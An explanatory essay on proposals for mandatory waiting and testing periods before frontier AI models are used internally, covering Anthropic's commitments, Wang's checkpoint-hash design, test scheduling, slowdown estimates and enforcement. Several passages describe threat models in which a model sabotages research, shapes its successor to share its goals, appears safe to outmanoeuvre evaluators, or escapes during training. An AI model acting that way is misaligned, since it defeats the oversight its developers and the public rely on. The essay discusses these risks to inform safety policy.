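Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what is happening. AI models have helped build other models for years, by writing code to filter training data and making calculations on chips more efficient. Amodei thinks that full self-improvement may soon be possible and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously. A waiting period is a way to set a limit somewhere between the help models already give and full self-improvement.

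The proposal stops a company from using the model for research on more capable models during the waiting period, but it does not block release. The company could sell the model to the public on the day training ended, and its staff could use it to answer customers' questions. The waiting period itself does not require any testing. Amodei separately calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A law that required those tests to take place during the wait would turn it into a testing period.

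### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic has committed to a 14-day testing period, starting when training ends, for each model that advances the frontier. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure to keep pace with competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

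Two of Anthropic's other measures have no fixed length. The company has halted general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Some launches have slipped as a result, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided its alignment and security were not good enough for the next generation. He says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

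The pretraining delay also postpones the risk that someone steals the new weights, which a delay after training cannot do. Anthropic seems to have used the time for security and safety work. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

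An advantage of tying a delay to a condition is that the delay doesn't end just because a date has arrived. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its classifiers and security are good enough, and the people making that decision know what each extra week costs the company. A fixed number of days is cruder but much easier for outsiders to check.

### A fingerprint for each checkpoint

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a more detailed design, in which the developer must file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and wait a set number of calendar days before staff may use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different hash, so the auditor can later check, without ever holding a copy of the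 weights, that staff are using the version the developer filed.

A legislature would set the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Wang expects the necessary time to grow because more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those that appear in long tasks, in models with memory, or in large groups of agents. The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below an absolute level of capability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

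How a fixed testing period works depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose a developer has its first usable checkpoint 60 days before training ends, and the wait is 28 days.

| What starts the clock | Checkpoints the developer would file | When staff may use the final version |
|---|---|---|
| The first checkpoint | One, as early as possible | As soon as training ends |
| A checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final version, filed 10 days before training ends | One or a few | 18 days after training ends |
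| The final version | One | 28 days after training ends |
| Each checkpoint separately, as Wang prefers | Many | 28 days after training ends |

If the waiting period starts at the first checkpoint, it ends 32 days before the final version exists, and testers may never see what the last weeks of training added. Starting it at the final version solves this, but staff then can't use the new model until 88 days after the first checkpoint. Starting it at a checkpoint similar to the final version is a compromise, but it gives the developer a reason to describe quite different checkpoints as similar. The auditor would therefore need something like the equivalence margins used for re-runs.

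With a separate clock for each checkpoint, staff can use an older version while newer ones wait. If the wait is *X* days and the developer files a checkpoint every *k* days, the newest version available to staff is always between

*X* and *X* + *k*

days old. With a 28-day wait, weekly filing keeps it between 28 and 35 days old, while filing every four weeks lets it become as much as 56 days old. Filing a hash takes almost no effort, so a developer that wants its staff to have recent versions will file often.

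But each of those checkpoints also needs testing. About *X*/*k* checkpoints are waiting at any time. With weekly filing, that is 4 for a 28-day wait and 13 for a 90-day wait. No developer could have experts thoroughly examine 13 checkpoints at once. A developer would probably use staged gating, so many checkpoints would complete the wait after only a light check.

Wang also considered blocking further training, but rejected the idea because developers would submit fewer checkpoints. If each filing stopped training for 10 days, five filings would add 50 days to a run, and with a 90-day wait they would add 450, so developers would file as rarely as the law allowed. Wang also worries about an "algorithmic overhang", in which researchers would keep improving their methods while training was paused, and the next model could then make a larger and less predictable jump.

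Wang's rule does little about harm that occurs during training, because it lets training continue. It also allows safety tests from the first day. The rule would therefore not have prevented OpenAI's model from reaching the internet in September, which happened during training, or the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

### Which tests fit into the wait

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the longest waiting period. It suggests that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This is meant to slow AI development and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals.

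| Proposal | Length | What starts the clock | What the developer may not do before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AEF-1 | 20 business days | Not stated in the quoted lines | No ban in the quoted lines |
| Wang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing of the hash | Use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing |
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days | End of training | Use the model to improve future models |
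| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days | End of training | Use the model to improve future models |
| Lifland and colleagues | About 9 months | End of training | Use the model for AI research |

The example schedule had a 4-day test suite, a 21-day red-team exercise, a 70-day uplift study and 3 days for the decision. If the weights stay frozen throughout the wait, the tests fit as follows.

| Wait | Longest test that fits | Test suite | Red-team exercise | Uplift study |
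|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | Yes | No | No |
| 14 days | 11 days | Yes | No | No |
| 28 days | 25 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 days | 57 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90 days | 87 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Extending the testing period from 14 days to 28 therefore makes a big difference, because it gives experts time to finish their work on the final weights. Extending it from 28 days to 60 doesn't allow any further type of test in this example, although red-teamers could use the extra month to follow up on what they found. The uplift study needs 73 days, including the decision, so a 60-day period is 13 days too short.

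A 90-day wait is long enough for an uplift study only if the developer has a trial ready to start. The Active Site trial ran for 58 days from its first session to its last. A 60-day wait would have left two days for grading, analysis and the decision, while a 90-day wait would have left 32. Even then, the organisers would have needed to recruit participants and obtain every approval before the wait began.

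All these testing periods depend on the model staying frozen. If post-training continues during the wait, the red-teamers have more time but are still testing an outdated checkpoint. Anthropic's wait starts when training ends, so it should avoid this problem unless the company resumes training later, but it is too short for the red-team exercise.

### How much a wait slows AI development

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait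 delayed it by 126.

The total delay is longer than one testing period because every new frontier model has to wait. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which in the simulation is only slightly behind. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so it loses only 30 days. If the new model makes research only 25 per cent faster, the company loses 12 days.

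Häggström made a rougher calculation, assuming six more generations of models before Anthropic loses control and no progress during each wait. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and six 60-day waits to 360. Gould and Bostock's figures are both less than half as large, which shows how much the delay depends on whether research continues during the wait. Their estimate also depends on the takeoff model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can yet check against a real case of full self-improvement. The comparison between 14-day and 60-day waits is probably more reliable than either estimate alone.

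In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not add that much time. A limit on computing power might slow development more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They measure the delay to a different event than Gould and Bostock do, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), from the same project as Larsen and Dean's paper, finds that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, it favours using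 both, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

A 14-day wait is a weak way to slow AI development, since it delays superintelligence by only 37 days, but it can still be valuable for testing. If two weeks of tests reveal that a model sabotages research, the company learns this before the model has helped to build its successor. A cap on computing power would not guarantee testers those two weeks.

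### The price of waiting

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company alone adopted a 60-day wait and lost the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, it could lose most or all of its lead over its American rivals. Häggström objects that Amodei should not make longer waits conditional on what competitors do, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this. That argument is strong for someone who shares Häggström's view of the danger, but Amodei doesn't, because he believes companies can build AI safely. He also thinks a company at the front can persuade others to adopt its safety practices.

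Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's announcement. Its shares added to their morning gains and closed up 15.9 per cent, according to ABC News. Investors might react differently to a 90-day wait for every new model.

For the United States as a whole, the loss may be smaller than these figures suggest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. A country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, which becomes more valuable as AI improves. Parrack says this advantage could fail, for example if export controls collapsed or if China pooled its computing power when American companies couldn't. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because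 Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and weaker methods to steal. Neither argument applies to a single American company that falls behind its American rivals because it waits and they don't.

Waiting also delays correcting faults that staff discover in real work. Under Wang's rule, the corrected weights have a new hash and must start a new wait. If the correction takes 5 days, staff get the improved version 33 days after discovering the fault if the wait is 28 days, and 95 days after if it is 90 days. Meanwhile, they have to use the faulty version or go back to an older one. The developer may decide that a small fault isn't worth correcting.

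Wang includes an exception for emergencies. The auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a corrected one could counter it. A public body would then have to confirm or revoke the permission. Ordinary corrections would still have to wait, but a regulator could accept a shorter period for them if the new version passed a confirmatory re-run within a margin set in advance. However, a developer might then present a large change as a series of small ones.

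Finally, a fixed period can pass without any testing. Anthropic would meet its 14-day commitment, as worded, even if it left the model untouched for two weeks. Even with a duty to test, days are wasted if testers get access late, or if they don't know that they have the final weights, as happened to METR with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A 20-business-day period could also start just before a holiday, when the developer's staff are slow to answer questions.

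It would help if the wait ended only after the minimum number of days had passed and the developer had finished a published list of tests. The minimum period should start when the testers have working access. Requiring both the wait and the tests removes the reason to test slowly or not at all, but the list would need regular revision, and someone other than the developer should have a say in it.

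### Delaying only the public release

Some well-intentioned delays might make the world less safe. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post of personal views on an AI Futures Project blog, tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

The argument concerns AI models that could take control from people, either for their own goals or on behalf of a small group. Such a model might act only after its release, but its goals would come from the earlier model the company used internally to build it. Testing the later model before release may be too late, because by then it might be able to appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Delaying release also widens the gap between what companies have and what the public knows. Governments, outside researchers and ordinary users then have less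 time to understand the technology and respond, while the company gains power relative to everyone else.

Anthropic's current measures could produce a gap between internal use and public release. After 14 days, its staff may use a new frontier model to help build the next one, but public release has to wait until the misuse classifiers improve, however long that takes. Anthropic has reduced the problem by delaying pretraining and by postponing the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

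The post also gives weight to several objections. A delay probably does reduce the risk of misuse in the short term, because attackers can't use a model they don't have. Biological weapons are a harder case than cyberattacks because defenders are at a greater disadvantage, although refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Early release also lets competitors use the model in their own research, which the post describes as possibly the biggest drawback. Delaying public release might also be a first step towards delays inside companies.

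The warning applies most strongly to dangers that begin with AI research inside the company. It applies much less to a model that could help someone make a virus, because the likely attackers are among the public and a few weeks of testing could prevent irreversible harm. A developer can reasonably delay release for that reason, but it should not treat the delay as protection against a misaligned model that its own researchers are already using.

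Several existing laws focus on release. Examples in *Beware delaying public deployment* include California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish risk assessments before they release a frontier model, and the EU's AI Act, which sets conditions for offering the most capable models on the European market. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes to cover internal use as well, by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. This would prevent a company from using a model in secret for months. It would also encourage the company to release the model sooner, because testing before release would delay its own use of the model. Brinton's rule would therefore also need a minimum testing period.

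### Who would enforce a common rule

A company can adopt a 14-day wait by itself, but a wait of 60 or 90 days would probably need an enforced rule that binds its rivals too. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law and an agency to adjust the length of the wait. In Wang's design, the legislature sets the length and an auditor keeps the hashes. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, though outside auditors would need extensive access to check what the companies were doing.

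Wang's proposal restricts more useful work than Amodei's but is much easier to audit. Wang would ban nearly all internal use, so ordinary staff work with a checkpoint still in its testing period would be a violation. Amodei would ban only using the checkpoint to improve the next model, so an auditor would have to work out whether an engineer who used it to repair a data system was doing that or routine maintenance. Alignment research raises the same difficulty, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more capable.

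In either case, a hash proves only which weights the developer filed, not whether somebody is running another copy elsewhere. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a simple delay to internal deployment requires audited records of how a company uses its computing power. Otherwise, the company could do the forbidden research on unmonitored computers.

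The website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* describes how this could work. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the time, the model and any AI research jobs that the model started. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think stronger measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, but a small error is a bigger problem for a ban than for a cap on computing power. A company that misreports 6 per cent of its computing power might still roughly comply with a cap, but that could be enough to give a few important research teams a forbidden model.

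American enforcement would also cover only companies subject to American law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A slowdown that long would need an international agreement, with inspectors both countries trusted. A 28-day or 90-day testing period is a more modest aim, and American regulators could impose it on American companies without waiting for China to agree.
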